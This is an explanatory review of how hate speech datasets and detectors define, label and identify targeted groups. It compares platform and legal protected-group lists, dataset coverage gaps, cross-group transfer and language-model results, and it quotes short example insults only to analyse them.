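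Caste shows how a list reflects the places its writers had in mind. Dalits, whom other Hindus historically treated as untouchable, face a great deal of abuse in South Asia. Both platforms list caste, and Meta cites references to Dalits as menial labourers as an example of a harmful stereotype. In the EU, a prosecutor might try to use the word "descent" to cover caste, but the Council of the European Union explains that the word refers mainly to people whose ancestors could be identified by characteristics such as race or colour, which doesn't obviously describe caste. The MHS form has no caste category, so one annotator might write "Dalits" in the "Other" box under race and another in the box under religion. Their answers would then count as a disagreement even though they had identified the same group.

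Attacks on a country can be hard to separate from attacks on its people. Meta protects people but not "concepts or institutions", so "France is a joke" is acceptable and "the French are a joke" may not be. However, Meta will remove an attack on an institution or belief if the attack is likely to contribute to imminent violence, intimidation or discrimination against the people associated with that institution or belief. Moderators consider circumstances such as an election or a conflict, so they might leave up an attack on a religion in a quiet week and remove the same words during a riot. Annotators who see only the text can't make that distinction.

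TRuST has separate labels for Chinese and Asian people. On the MHS form, an annotator has to decide whether an insult to Chinese people is about race, and tick "Asian", or about nationality, and tick "a specific country". TRuST's "Chinese" label avoids that decision. But researchers who want all the texts about Asian people in TRuST have to combine the two labels, or they will undercount them.

### "Female drivers"

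Many insults target only part of a protected group. Facebook taught its moderators to protect white men but not female drivers or Black children, according to training slides that ProPublica published in 2017. The company protected a group only if every trait in its description was on a list of protected characteristics, which included race and gender but not age or driving.

The rule was easy to apply, but a user could remove a group's protection by adding a word. "Women are idiots" broke the rules, but "women drivers are idiots" did not, even though the second insult relies on a stereotype about women. Meta now protects age in combination with another protected characteristic, so Black children are covered. It also gives some protection to traits such as occupation when they appear in such a combination. It is unclear whether driving counts as one of these traits.

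A sensible test is whether the writer would say the same about people who have the unprotected trait but not the protected one. Someone who complains about female drivers is usually contrasting them with male drivers, so the complaint is about gender. Someone who writes that "Muslim terrorists belong in prison" probably thinks other terrorists belong there too, so the remark is mainly about terrorism.

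Meta uses a cruder method for cases like the second one. Its ban on first-tier attacks does not apply to groups "described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes", or to less than half of a group, so a user may claim that some immigrants are murderers but not that immigrants are. These exceptions allow ordinary crime reporting, but they also let a writer put the crime in the description, as in "immigrant rapists are animals", and rely on readers to apply the insult to immigrants in general. Read literally, the exception for less than half of a group would also remove protection from female politicians, who are a tiny minority of women, though Meta presumably had phrases like "some women" in mind.

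Target labels avoid most of this difficulty. An annotator who reads an insult to female drivers can tick "women" without deciding whether the insult deserves removal.

### Lists in test sets and prompts

A dataset can cover fewer groups than its definition of hate allows. HateCheck has 3,728 test sentences, and the hateful ones target seven groups: women, transgender people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. These include groups defined by gender and religion, but not men or Jews, so a detector could get a perfect score without recognising any attack on Jews. The groups a dataset names may also differ from those that appear in its posts.

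Researchers who use language models as detectors often write the list of groups that count as targets into the prompt. Tonneau and colleagues did this in their study of how Twitter moderated hate speech. They first had native speakers label 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, using definitions based on Twitter's policy at the time. Abuse counted as hateful if it targeted a protected group and as offensive otherwise. The main definition gave six characteristics as examples: race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation.

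They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to classify tweets, using a prompt that listed eleven characteristics. These are the ten on Meta's list, with "gender" in place of "sex", plus age. The prompt introduced the list with "such as", so other characteristics could also count. But it also told the model to classify a post as non-hateful if it was merely "political", so GPT-5.1 is unlikely to treat a political party as an eligible target.

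The difference between the two lists could produce errors unrelated to the model's abilities. For example, disability is in the prompt but not among the annotators' six examples. If a tweet abused disabled people, GPT-5.1 might answer "hate" while the annotators, if they took the six examples as a complete list, answered "offensive". The model would then be marked wrong for following its instructions. Tonneau and colleagues checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, but this would not catch a tweet that all three had called offensive. Such tweets may well be rare, and both sets of instructions left some room for judgement, but it would have been safer to give the annotators and the model the same list.

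Hu and Lee left groups out of their prompt altogether. They gave models a definition close to the UN's and asked for a verdict with an explanation. The list comes in later, when their software scores the explanation. Users can choose a list of groups based on the policies of the UN, Meta, YouTube or Twitter, or supply their own. The score is:

HateXScore = (HTC + QF + TGI + CC) / 4

HTC is 1 if the explanation reaches a clear conclusion. QF measures whether the explanation quotes the words that influenced the model's verdict. TGI is 1 if the explanation mentions a group on the chosen list. CC, the consistency check, is 1 for a hateful verdict only if QF is high enough and TGI is 1.

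The explanation for "hate white people" scored 1 on all four parts, for a total of 1. If a user who agrees with Matsuda supplies a list that matches nothing in the explanation, TGI falls to 0, which makes CC 0 as well, and the total drops to 0.5, even though the post, the verdict and the explanation have not changed. A low score could therefore mean that the model reasoned badly or that the user chose a different list.

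The consistency check also assumes that harmless posts do not involve groups. For a non-hateful verdict, CC is 1 only if the explanation mentions no group on the list. If a model correctly calls "Muslims have been the kindest neighbours we ever had" harmless and explains that it praises Muslims, it fails the check because the explanation mentions Muslims.

### Targets without protection

A group can be the target of a post even if no policy protects it. The difference is easiest to see if the insult stays the same and only the group changes. Suppose that a user writes "They are all cockroaches" about each of these groups:

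| Group | Box on the MHS form | On the EU's list? | Protected by Meta? | Protected by YouTube? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Muslims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Men | Men | No | Yes | Yes |
| Immigrants | Immigrants | Not by name | Yes, from this insult | Yes |
| Dalits | Only "Other" | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| People over 65 | 65 and over | No | No | Yes |
| Veterans | None | No | No | Yes |
| Republicans | Political identity | No | No | No |
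| Female journalists | Women | No | Partly | Probably |
| Journalists | None | No | No | No |

Every one of these posts has a target in the ordinary descriptive sense, because any reader can tell which group the writer is insulting. The columns for the EU, Meta and YouTube concern a different question, which is whether a law or a company has chosen to protect that group. Journalists do not become less of a target because nobody has listed them. (An individual journalist may have other protection. YouTube, for instance, has a separate harassment policy for attacks on identifiable people.)

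When researchers use a list of protected groups as their list of possible targets, they can't mark the posts in the bottom row as having a target. Under Tonneau and colleagues' scheme, an annotator would label the insult to journalists "offensive", the same label as a tweet that swears at a broken printer. The scheme's three labels were enough to check whether Twitter enforced its own rules, which was the study's purpose, but they couldn't be used to count attacks on journalists before an election.

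Researchers could avoid the problem by recording targets from a broad list and applying a policy afterwards. Let y[g] = 1 if a post targets group g, let a[g] = 1 if it attacks that group, and let L be the set of groups that a policy protects. The post contains an attack on a protected group if:

y[g] × a[g] = 1 for at least one g in L

When a platform adds a category, such as veterans, or drops one, the researchers change L and rerun the calculation without having anyone reread the posts. They would still need a separate rule for policies like Meta's, where protection depends on the severity of the attack.

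This works only for groups that annotators could record, and a form that listed every occupation and political party would be unusable. Letting workers type in any group, as Sap and colleagues did, solves that problem, but then somebody has to sort the answers. A fixed list with a write-in "Other" box is probably the best compromise, as long as the researchers read the entries.

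## Differences between the groups a dataset names and the groups it contains

A dataset's definition of hate can cover every religion while its posts contain no hostility to Hindus. Yu and colleagues describe such gaps by listing three kinds of targets for a dataset. Conceptualized targets are the groups the creators name in their definition of hate. Operationalized targets are the groups the creators take steps to capture, such as by searching for words about those groups or giving annotators labels for them. Detected targets are the groups that appear in the finished dataset, whether or not the creators meant to include them.

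Yu and colleagues give the example of a researcher who defines hate as attacks based on race, gender or religion but takes steps to capture only attacks based on gender. The finished dataset also includes attacks based on political ideology. This could happen if the researcher searched for insults to women and found the tweet "Socialist women are vermin", which also attacks socialists.

| List | Groups in the example |
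|---|---|
| Conceptualized | Race, gender, religion |
| Operationalized | Gender |
| Detected | Gender, political ideology |

Someone who reads only the definition may expect a detector trained on this data to recognise antisemitism, even though the researcher never looked for it. A group that the dataset contains but doesn't name causes a different problem. Yu and colleagues warn that a classifier meant to find hate towards women could instead find opposition to left-wing ideology, if the two often occur together in the training posts. Moderators who used it would then remove political opinions.

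### What dataset creators declare

Yu and colleagues screened 2,533 papers and kept 341, which introduced 492 datasets up to March 2022. They counted a category if a dataset's creators had named it in their definition or taken steps to capture it. They merged the two lists because the people reading the papers often struggled to tell the two apart.

| Category | Datasets | Share of all 492 |
|---|---|---|
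| Race | 188 | 38% |
| Gender | 172 | 35% |
| Religion | 158 | 32% |
| Sexuality | 110 | 22% |
| Political affiliation | 92 | 19% |
| Other, such as celebrities or students | 103 | 21% |
| *No group named* | 178 | 36% |

(A dataset can appear in several rows.)

Few datasets cover age, body image or social class. The 178 datasets that name no group may not need to, for example if they were built to study general rudeness. The table counts datasets, not posts, so a dataset that mentions religion only once, in its definition, counts as much as one with thousands of labelled posts about Muslims.

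English accounts for 61% of the datasets, and Arabic is next at 8%. The most common category is race in English, German, Portuguese and Italian, gender in Spanish and French, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian. A team that translated Arabic data to make up for scarce Spanish data would therefore get a lot of religious hatred and probably not much about women. Yu and colleagues read only papers written in English, so they will have missed some local work.

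### Fifteen datasets checked against their own posts

Yu and colleagues looked more closely at 15 widely cited English datasets that were easy to obtain. Only three labelled the same groups that their creators had defined as targets. In seven, the creators named groups in their definition but did not label which groups the posts involved. They often mentioned the groups in the instructions but asked annotators only whether a post was hateful. Two datasets labelled more groups than their creators had defined. One was meant to study hostility to immigrants, but its creators found many posts about politicians and added a category for them. The remaining three datasets neither defined nor labelled target groups.

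Yu and colleagues then searched the hateful posts for words associated with eleven categories of people. Among datasets that declared any targets, a single undeclared category accounted for 1% to 16% of the hateful posts. The highest figure appears to be for political groups in a 2017 dataset by Gao and Huang.

These percentages are rough. Yu and colleagues checked 33 posts by hand, three for each category, and found the right target in 21. They report an average precision of 68%, though 21 out of 33 is 64%. With so few posts, the true figure could plausibly be between 47% and 78%. The method did worst on age and body image. A keyword also shows only that a post mentions a group. For example, a post that attacks a senator for supporting gay marriage contains the word "gay" but may not target gay people.

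Yu and colleagues did not measure recall, but their results suggest that it was low for some datasets. Nearly all the tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled "racist" or "sexist" should involve a group, yet the search found none in 54% of them, compared with only 5% of the hateful tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset. The likely reason for the difference is that Davidson and colleagues' search terms and much of Yu and colleagues' word list both came from Hatebase. The method works best on datasets whose creators used similar words to find posts.

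Yu and colleagues also noticed that datasets tended to contain more posts about the groups they defined when their creators had also labelled those groups. Groups that appeared only in the definition were often rare or missing from the posts. This seems plausible, because a team labelling a group will soon notice if it has no examples, but three datasets are not much evidence.

### How groups disappear

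A keyword search can remove a group before anyone reads a post. If people write N hostile posts about a group, and a share k of them contain a word on the search list, the search returns

n = N × k

posts. Suppose there are 1,000 hostile posts about Black people and 1,000 about disabled people. If 80% of the former contain a listed slur and 10% of the latter do, the researchers will collect 800 and 100. The dataset will make one group look eight times as hated as the other. Of the 170 datasets in Yu and colleagues' review whose creators explained how they chose posts, 52 relied on such a list and 57 used at least some random sampling.

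Groups can also disappear after labelling, when researchers drop those with too few posts. The HateXplain form named 16 groups, but only ten had the 100 posts that Mathew and colleagues required. Christians, Hindus, Buddhists, men, heterosexual people and Indigenous people fell short. The researchers also removed other categories of gender and sexual orientation because so few posts involved them.

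Requiring a minimum number of posts per group makes sense. If a team holds back a tenth of the data for testing, a group with 100 posts has about ten test posts, and one mistake noticeably changes its recall. But the minimum removes a group from the analysis while leaving its posts in the data. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts 23 groups in HateXplain's labels. The three most common make up 44.4% of the labelled cases and the ten least common only 2.7%. A detector can still learn from the posts about those ten groups, but there are too few to measure reliably what it has learned.

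Merging categories avoids small samples but hides groups in another way. Suppose a team combines 950 hateful posts about gay people with 50 about transgender people under "LGBTQ+". A detector that finds all the posts about gay people and none about transgender people has 95% recall for the merged group. The team could publish that number without noticing that the detector doesn't work for transgender people.

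### Datasets compared with a day on Twitter

To find out which groups are missing, researchers need posts that were not selected by topic. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most people tweet in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators read each tweet and, if they judged it hateful, typed in the group it targeted.

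Up to 66% of the hate in German targeted political groups, but none of the hate in Arabic did. Religious groups, mostly Muslims, were the target of 41% of the hate in India and none in Kenya. Caste-based hate appeared only in India. The team compared these shares with Yu and colleagues' figures and with its own survey of datasets for the four countries. In 8 of the 12 samples, political hate was much more common on Twitter than in the datasets. Religious hate was less common on Twitter than in the datasets.

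Part of this gap comes from definitions. Tonneau and colleagues counted "Greens are vermin" as hateful, but a team that copied its list of groups from Meta or YouTube would have called it merely offensive. Timing also matters. Brazil held a general election eleven days after the tweets were posted, which probably made the Portuguese sample more political than usual. The samples contain only between 31 hateful tweets, in Kenya, and 430, in India, so the shares for the smaller samples are imprecise.

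The team also tested whether detectors work better where the datasets resemble real hate. They represented the datasets by a list of shares a, one for each category of target, and the hateful tweets by a similar list h, and measured the similarity of the two as

cos(a, h) = Σ a_g h_g / (√Σ a_g² × √Σ h_g²)

The similarity is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the lists have no category in common. Suppose the datasets are 60% about race and 40% about religion, while the tweets are 20% about race, 20% about religion and 60% about politics. Their similarity is then about 0.42.

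Across the 12 samples, the best detector's performance had a correlation of 0.76 with similarity and no significant correlation with the amount of labelled data. This suggests that more data about the same groups will not help much, but a correlation across 12 samples cannot establish a cause. Average precision, the performance measure, also tends to rise when hate is more common, which favoured India. The hateful tweets that the detectors ranked too low to flag are better evidence. Political targets were overrepresented among these tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and racial and religious targets were mostly underrepresented.

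### Training on one group and testing on another

Comparisons between languages reflect many differences besides the targets. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of the target more directly. It pooled four English datasets, including HateXplain and the MHS corpus, and built a separate collection of posts for each group that had at least 900 hateful examples. Ten groups qualified, but disabled people and political groups had too few examples, so a minimum count limited this study too.

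In each collection, 30% of the posts were hateful, with equal numbers from each source. The rest were harmless posts that either concerned the same group or had no target label. The researchers trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on 60% of each collection and tested it on the remaining 40% of every collection. They repeated the training five times and averaged the results. These are some of the F1 scores for hate:

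| Trained on hate towards | Tested on: Black people | Jews | Muslims and Arabs | LGBTQ+ people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | **0.78** | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Jews | 0.21 | **0.80** | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 0.39 | 0.57 | **0.77** | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.72** | 0.29 |
| Women | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.57 | **0.70** |

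The scores along the diagonal, where classifiers were tested on the same group they had trained on, are respectable. On other groups, most of the classifiers did worse than a program that calls every post hateful. If 30% of the test posts are hateful, such a program has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.46.

Classifiers transferred better between groups in the same demographic category. When Yoder and colleagues combined the groups by category, a classifier trained on hate based on race or ethnicity scored 0.77 on the same kind of hate, 0.74 on religion and 0.42 on gender and sexuality. The religion score overstates how well the classifier transfers to a different category, because people often attack Jews and Muslims over both ethnicity and religion, and the source datasets do not always separate Muslims from Arabs.

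Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalized mattered less. The researchers classed white people, men and Christians as dominant, and trained one classifier on hate towards dominant groups and another on hate towards marginalized ones. The classifier trained on marginalized groups scored 0.73 on marginalized groups and 0.61 on dominant groups. The one trained on dominant groups scored only 0.58 on dominant groups.

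This comparison is a little unfair, because the marginalized collection had about 21 times as many training posts and covered race, religion and gender. But the results for single groups show a similar pattern. A classifier trained on hate towards women scored 0.59 on hate towards men, higher than both its score on hate towards Black people and the 0.47 scored by the classifier trained on hate towards men.

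Yoder and colleagues also removed hate towards dominant groups from seven datasets to see whether it had been confusing the classifiers. Performance improved significantly in two, but removing hate towards other groups of similar frequency also improved it in two, so the effect was not specific to dominant groups. These results show only that insults to dominant groups are worded like other hate of the same category. They do not settle the dispute about whether such insults should count as hate speech.

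The main weakness of the experiment is the unequal size of the collections. The one for women had 27,960 training posts and the one for Jews had 5,080, which may partly explain why the collection for women produced a better all-round classifier. Yoder and colleagues doubt that size explains much, since classifiers trained on small collections could still do well within their own category. They also point to differences in vocabulary. The words most typical of hate towards Jews include "oven" and "gas", while those for Muslims and Arabs include "terrorist" and "bomb". Learning to rely on "oven" does very little to help a classifier recognise an insult to women.

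### Insults tied to one group

People can apply most insults to any group. Calling Mongolians terrorists is as derogatory as calling Muslims terrorists, but a model trained on posts where the word appears only with "Muslims" may not detect the insult to Mongolians. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with about 364,000 machine-written posts, in which each insult or threat appears equally often with every target.

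Gemma-2-9B, trained to find threats in PLEAD, a set of posts written by people, scored 0.74 on a variant of F1 when tested on other PLEAD posts, but only 0.57 on the balanced, machine-written posts. The odd style of machine-written text could explain some of the drop, but not all of it, because a model trained on the balanced posts scored 0.73 on PLEAD, almost as high as the model trained on PLEAD itself. The model trained on PLEAD seems to have learned from its posts which threats go with which groups.

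Calabrese and colleagues also built a test with targets missing from their training data, such as pregnant women, veterans, Ukrainians and Pacific Islanders. They report that replacing part of the natural training data with balanced posts improved results on such unfamiliar combinations without reducing performance on PLEAD.

Larger language models' verdicts depend less on which group is named, but some models still judge the same sentence differently for different groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes a test that changed only the group's name in hateful sentences from HateCheck. The change reversed the verdict for 10.5% of the sentence templates with Hy4, 6.2% with a DeepSeek model, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. HateCheck's seven groups are all common in hate speech datasets, so these figures may be too low for less common groups such as Mongolians.

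### Groups that become targets later

A war or an epidemic can create targets that no existing dataset covers. A target classifier with a fixed list of answers cannot name a group outside that list. *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues, 2021) calls this limitation a "closed world". A hate detector only has to classify a post as hateful or not, so it could in principle recognise hate towards a group absent from its training data.

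*Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing hate detectors on 600 tweets about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 237 of which human labelers had marked as hateful. In the first quarter of 2022, the detectors found only 37% and 24% of the hateful tweets, although most of the tweets they flagged were hateful (precision was 0.85 and 0.92). Both detectors were then retrained every quarter on the previous quarter's tweets, and by the last quarter their recall had reached 87% and 81%. That final test had only 60 tweets, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

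Retraining takes months of labelling, so Vishwamitra and colleagues tried adding the names of new targets and new insults to a prompt for GPT-4. Its recall on the invasion tweets was 93% in the first quarter. High agreement was to be expected, because the prompt contained the same questions as the annotators' instructions, about a target, derogatory words and whether the words were aimed at the target. The team had also found tweets through hashtags, including one that swore at Vladimir Putin, so part of the result may concern insults to one man and not hostility to Russians or Ukrainians.

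Negretti and Raimundo (2024), in *Evaluating Hate Speech Detection to Unseen Target Groups*, collected 1,021,221 tweets about the war and looked for hatred of Slavic people. An existing detector flagged 6%. They then hid the grammatical subject of each sentence in a sample of 20,000 tweets and reran a detector trained on TOXIGEN. Its classification stayed the same for 92.7% of the tweets, compared with 67.0% of TOXIGEN's statements about Latino people. They suggest that the detector had learned to react to words for Latino people but nothing about Slavic people.

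That may be right, but nobody labelled the tweets, so the test cannot show whether the detector misses anti-Slavic hate. A classification that doesn't depend on the group's name can even be a good sign. TOXIGEN's statements are also usually about a group, whereas the subject of a tweet about the war may be "I" or "Zelensky", and hiding such a word would rarely change the classification.

More recent language models do fairly well on hate arising from the war and badly on some other new topics. Zhang and colleagues report these F1 scores:

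| Topic | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people during the pandemic | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Age | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Vaccines | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Masks | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The low scores may partly reflect a mismatch between the definition of hate speech in the prompt and the broader one behind the test's labels. When Zhang and colleagues used language models to label their own data, their prompt defined hate speech by race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin. If they used the same definition for this test, it covered Asian people, Russians and Ukrainians but not old people or people who refuse to wear masks. Unfamiliarity is probably not the main reason for the low scores, since these models appeared years after the pandemic began.

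## How well models identify targeted groups, and where they fail

A target detector makes a separate decision about each group on its list, so it can be right about one group and wrong about another in the same post. For a post x, it computes a probability p_g(x) for each group and predicts the label vector ŷ:

ŷ[g] = 1 if p_g(x) ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

With seven groups there are 2^7 = 128 possible answers, from no group to all seven. The groups' probabilities do not have to add up to 1, so evidence that a post is about women does not count against it being about Muslims too.

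### Black women, or Black people and women

Even a perfect label vector leaves something out. Compare "Black women make bad managers" with "Black people and women make bad managers". The first sentence is about people who are both Black and female. The second is about two overlapping groups, which include Black men and white women. We could write their targets as sets of descriptions:

- {{Black, woman}} for the first sentence
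- {{Black}, {woman}} for the second

A label vector records only which words appear somewhere inside the outer brackets. Both sentences therefore get a 1 for Black people and a 1 for women, and most labelling schemes can't tell them apart:

| Dataset | "Black women make bad managers" | "Black people and women make bad managers" |
|---|---|---|
| MHS corpus | Black, women | Black, women |
| HateXplain | Black, women | Black, women |
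| TRuST | One dominant group, or "other" | "Other" |
| Vidgen and colleagues' 2020 dataset | Black women | Presumably Black, women |

TRuST loses the most information because Atil and colleagues allowed only one target per text. They told annotators to choose the dominant group, or "other" if a text targeted several groups equally. A count of TRuST's texts targeting women will therefore miss those that target women and another group equally.

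Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the MHS corpus. A researcher who wants comments about Black women can select those with both labels, but will also get comments that mention a Black man and a white woman. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that future forms ask annotators to make the distinction, and mention a Portuguese dataset whose hierarchy of labels already allows it. A label for every combination would be impractical, since the form's seven racial groups and six gender groups make 42 pairs. It would be simpler to ask annotators who tick two boxes whether both refer to the same people.

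There is some evidence that detectors do badly on such combinations. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, trained BERT, a small language model, on Vidgen and colleagues' data. They measured how accurately it detected hate speech, which is a different task from naming the target, and broke the results down by group:

| Target | Accuracy | Training posts | Word overlap with the other posts |
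|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.81 | 1,580 | 0.79 |
| East Asian people | 0.74 | 144 | 0.47 |
| Women | 0.73 | 1,652 | 0.65 |
| Gay people | 0.67 | 580 | 0.71 |
| Gay men | 0.43 | 217 | 0.43 |
| Black women | 0.41 | 144 | 0.45 |

(Word overlap is the share of a group's most frequent words that are also frequent in the rest of the data.)

Of the 15 groups, the model scored lowest on Black women and gay men, both defined by two characteristics. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples and differences in vocabulary. Both probably contributed, but the model did far better on East Asian people, who had just as few training posts as Black women and almost the same word overlap. The samples may also be small, since a group needed only 25 test posts to qualify. At that size, the margin of error on an accuracy of 0.41 is about 19 percentage points either way.

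Shah and colleagues then changed the model to also estimate whether each word was being used hatefully. Accuracy rose to 0.59 for Black women and 0.57 for gay men, while overall accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.77.

### An earlier baseline on the MHS corpus

In 2022, Sachdeva and colleagues provided the main early results for target detection on the MHS corpus. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a larger relative of BERT, to predict the corpus's eight broad categories at once. They split the comments into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four.

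F1 was between 0.70 and 0.85 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion, the four most common categories. It was lower for national origin, politics, disability and age. Precision was usually higher than recall, so the model was more likely to miss a target than to flag one that wasn't there.

The model's ROC AUC was above 0.90 for all eight categories. This means that, for each category, the model had a better than 90% chance of scoring a random comment about the group higher than a random comment that was not about it. But when a category is rare, a classifier with a high ROC AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments are about age, and a detector flags 18 of them but also 5% of the other 980. That makes 49 false alarms, so only 27% of the flagged comments are about age.

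The PR AUC, which summarises precision at different levels of recall, was above 0.80 for the four common categories, above 0.60 for politics and disability, and below 0.30 for age.

Rarity alone probably does not explain the result for age. Disability was the next rarest category, yet the model did much better on it.

The model was mostly worse at identifying specific groups than broad categories. Its F1 score was 0.72 for Black people and about 0.65 for women. It identified comments about transgender people considerably better than comments about men, although the two were about equally common. This may be because comments about transgender people contain more distinctive words, whereas "man" and "guy" appear in comments about almost anything.

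Sachdeva and colleagues also looked at comments that either the annotators or the model had assigned to two categories. The model did well on unrelated pairs such as age and sexual orientation, though few comments had that pair. It did noticeably worse on national origin and politics, despite having more examples. A comment about Mexico and a border wall could concern either or both, so the model has to separate two categories that share much of their vocabulary.

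### From test sentences to Gab

Performance on new data depended heavily on the data. Sachdeva and colleagues applied the same model to HateCheck's test sentences and to posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, where only hateful posts have target labels. These were the F1 scores:

| Category | HateCheck | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Religion | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.64 |
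| Race | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Politics | – | 0.56 |
| National origin | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Disability | 0.96 | 0.24 |

The high HateCheck scores are not very impressive, because most of the test sentences name the group outright, as in "I hate" followed by the group's name. Matching words against a list of group names would probably score well too. Sachdeva and colleagues treat HateCheck as a sanity check, which seems right.

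The drop for disability, from 0.96 to 0.24, is the largest. It is not visible in the accuracy for disability on Gab, which was 0.972. So few posts had that label that the chance level was already 0.969.

Part of the drop may come from the choice of threshold. The PR AUC for disability on Gab was 0.41, so a different threshold might give a noticeably better F1 than 0.24. A team with a few hundred labelled Gab posts could look for one without retraining the model.

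The categories do not match exactly either. The Gab annotators labelled hate based on "mental/physical health status", which Sachdeva and colleagues mapped onto disability. A post saying that all depressed people are weak would fit the Gab category, but a model trained on the MHS corpus might not connect it with disability. For national origin, the Gab category covers nationality and region, while the MHS category also includes immigrants. Some of the errors therefore come from differences between the two annotation forms, and a better model would not remove them.

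### Language models on TRuST

Atil and colleagues tested whether large language models could name targets without special training. The models had to choose one of TRuST's 24 options for each of 982 texts. These are some of the results from 2025, with BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on TRuST for comparison:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (fine-tuned) | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 0.73 | 0.70 |
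| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| o4-mini | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Even Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than a program that always answers "no target", which would have an accuracy of 0.36, so it made some use of the prompt. The language models are all from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may well do better.

BERT's lead over GPT-4o is too small to show that it identifies targets better. One point of accuracy is about ten texts, which is within the margin of error. The F1 scores are even less stable if, as seems likely, they give every group equal weight, because some groups appear in very few test texts. Only seven texts are about Arab people, and only two are labelled "other gender". Misclassifying one of those two would halve the recall for that group and could move the average over 24 options by about two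 points, which is the entire F1 difference between BERT and GPT-4o.

Atil and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt helped every language model they tried it with. A single labelled example similar to the text being classified raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.48 to 0.64. In discussing these results, they imply that language models given examples could outperform fine-tuned models at identifying targets, but their abstract states that fine-tuned models always perform better. Asking GPT-4o and Sonnet to reason step by step made little difference.

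When Atil and colleagues replaced the 24 groups with broad categories, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.64, while BERT's rose from 0.72 to 0.79. They suggest that "other" is a confusing category. The prompt added to the confusion by leaving out that refugees and Middle Eastern people belong under "other" in TRuST, so a model could sensibly put them under "ethnicity". It also listed politics both as its own category and as part of "other". BERT could learn these conventions from thousands of labelled texts, but GPT-4o had to guess them.

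The overall scores don't show the large differences between groups. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy differed by 42 points between texts about Black people and texts about white people.

### A loss that penalises unequal errors

A developer can try to reduce such differences by changing the loss, which is the quantity that the training software minimises. The loss normally measures only the total error. If half the training posts are about Black people and 5% are about Pacific Islanders, a model can reduce the total a lot by improving on the first group without improving on the second.

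Gupta and colleagues, who argued that finding a target is separate from judging toxicity, designed a loss called Group Accuracy Parity (GAP) to prevent this. It begins with the error for each group g:

E_g = −(1/N) Σ [w₁ y log ŷ + w₀ (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Here N is the number of posts, y is 1 if a post targets the group and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the model's probability that it does. If a post targets the group, only the log ŷ term contributes to the loss. That loss is −log 0.9 = 0.11 for a predicted probability of 0.9 and −log 0.1 = 2.30 for 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

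The weights w₁ and w₀ compensate for rarity. If n₁ posts target the group and n₀ do not, then:

w₁ = N / (2n₁) and w₀ = N / (2n₀)

Of the 44,816 posts in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, 2,819 target Native Americans, so those posts get a weight of about 7.9 and the rest get about 0.53. Without the weights, the model could get a low error by never identifying Native Americans as a target.

The complete loss is:

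GAP = Σ E_g + λ Σ (E_i − E_j)²

The first sum is the total error over all groups. The second covers every pair of groups (21 pairs for seven groups) and grows as their errors move apart. Squaring makes every difference positive and makes one large gap count more than several small ones with the same total. The developer uses λ to set how much equality matters relative to total error.

An invented example with two groups and λ = 5 shows how this works:

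| | Error for group A | Error for group B | Total error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| B improves, A gets a little worse | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Only A gets worse | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The second row shows the result the designers want. Group B gains, and the loss falls even though the total error rises slightly. The third row is less attractive because nobody gains and group A is worse off, yet the loss still falls from 1.00 to 0.95. The formula doesn't prevent this kind of levelling down, but a smaller λ makes it less likely.

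Gupta and colleagues use the error E_g in the loss as a substitute for accuracy because E_g changes smoothly. Training software checks how a tiny change in the model's settings would affect the loss, and accuracy usually doesn't react to tiny changes. For example, if the probability for a post moves from 0.60 to 0.61, the model's answer is still yes.

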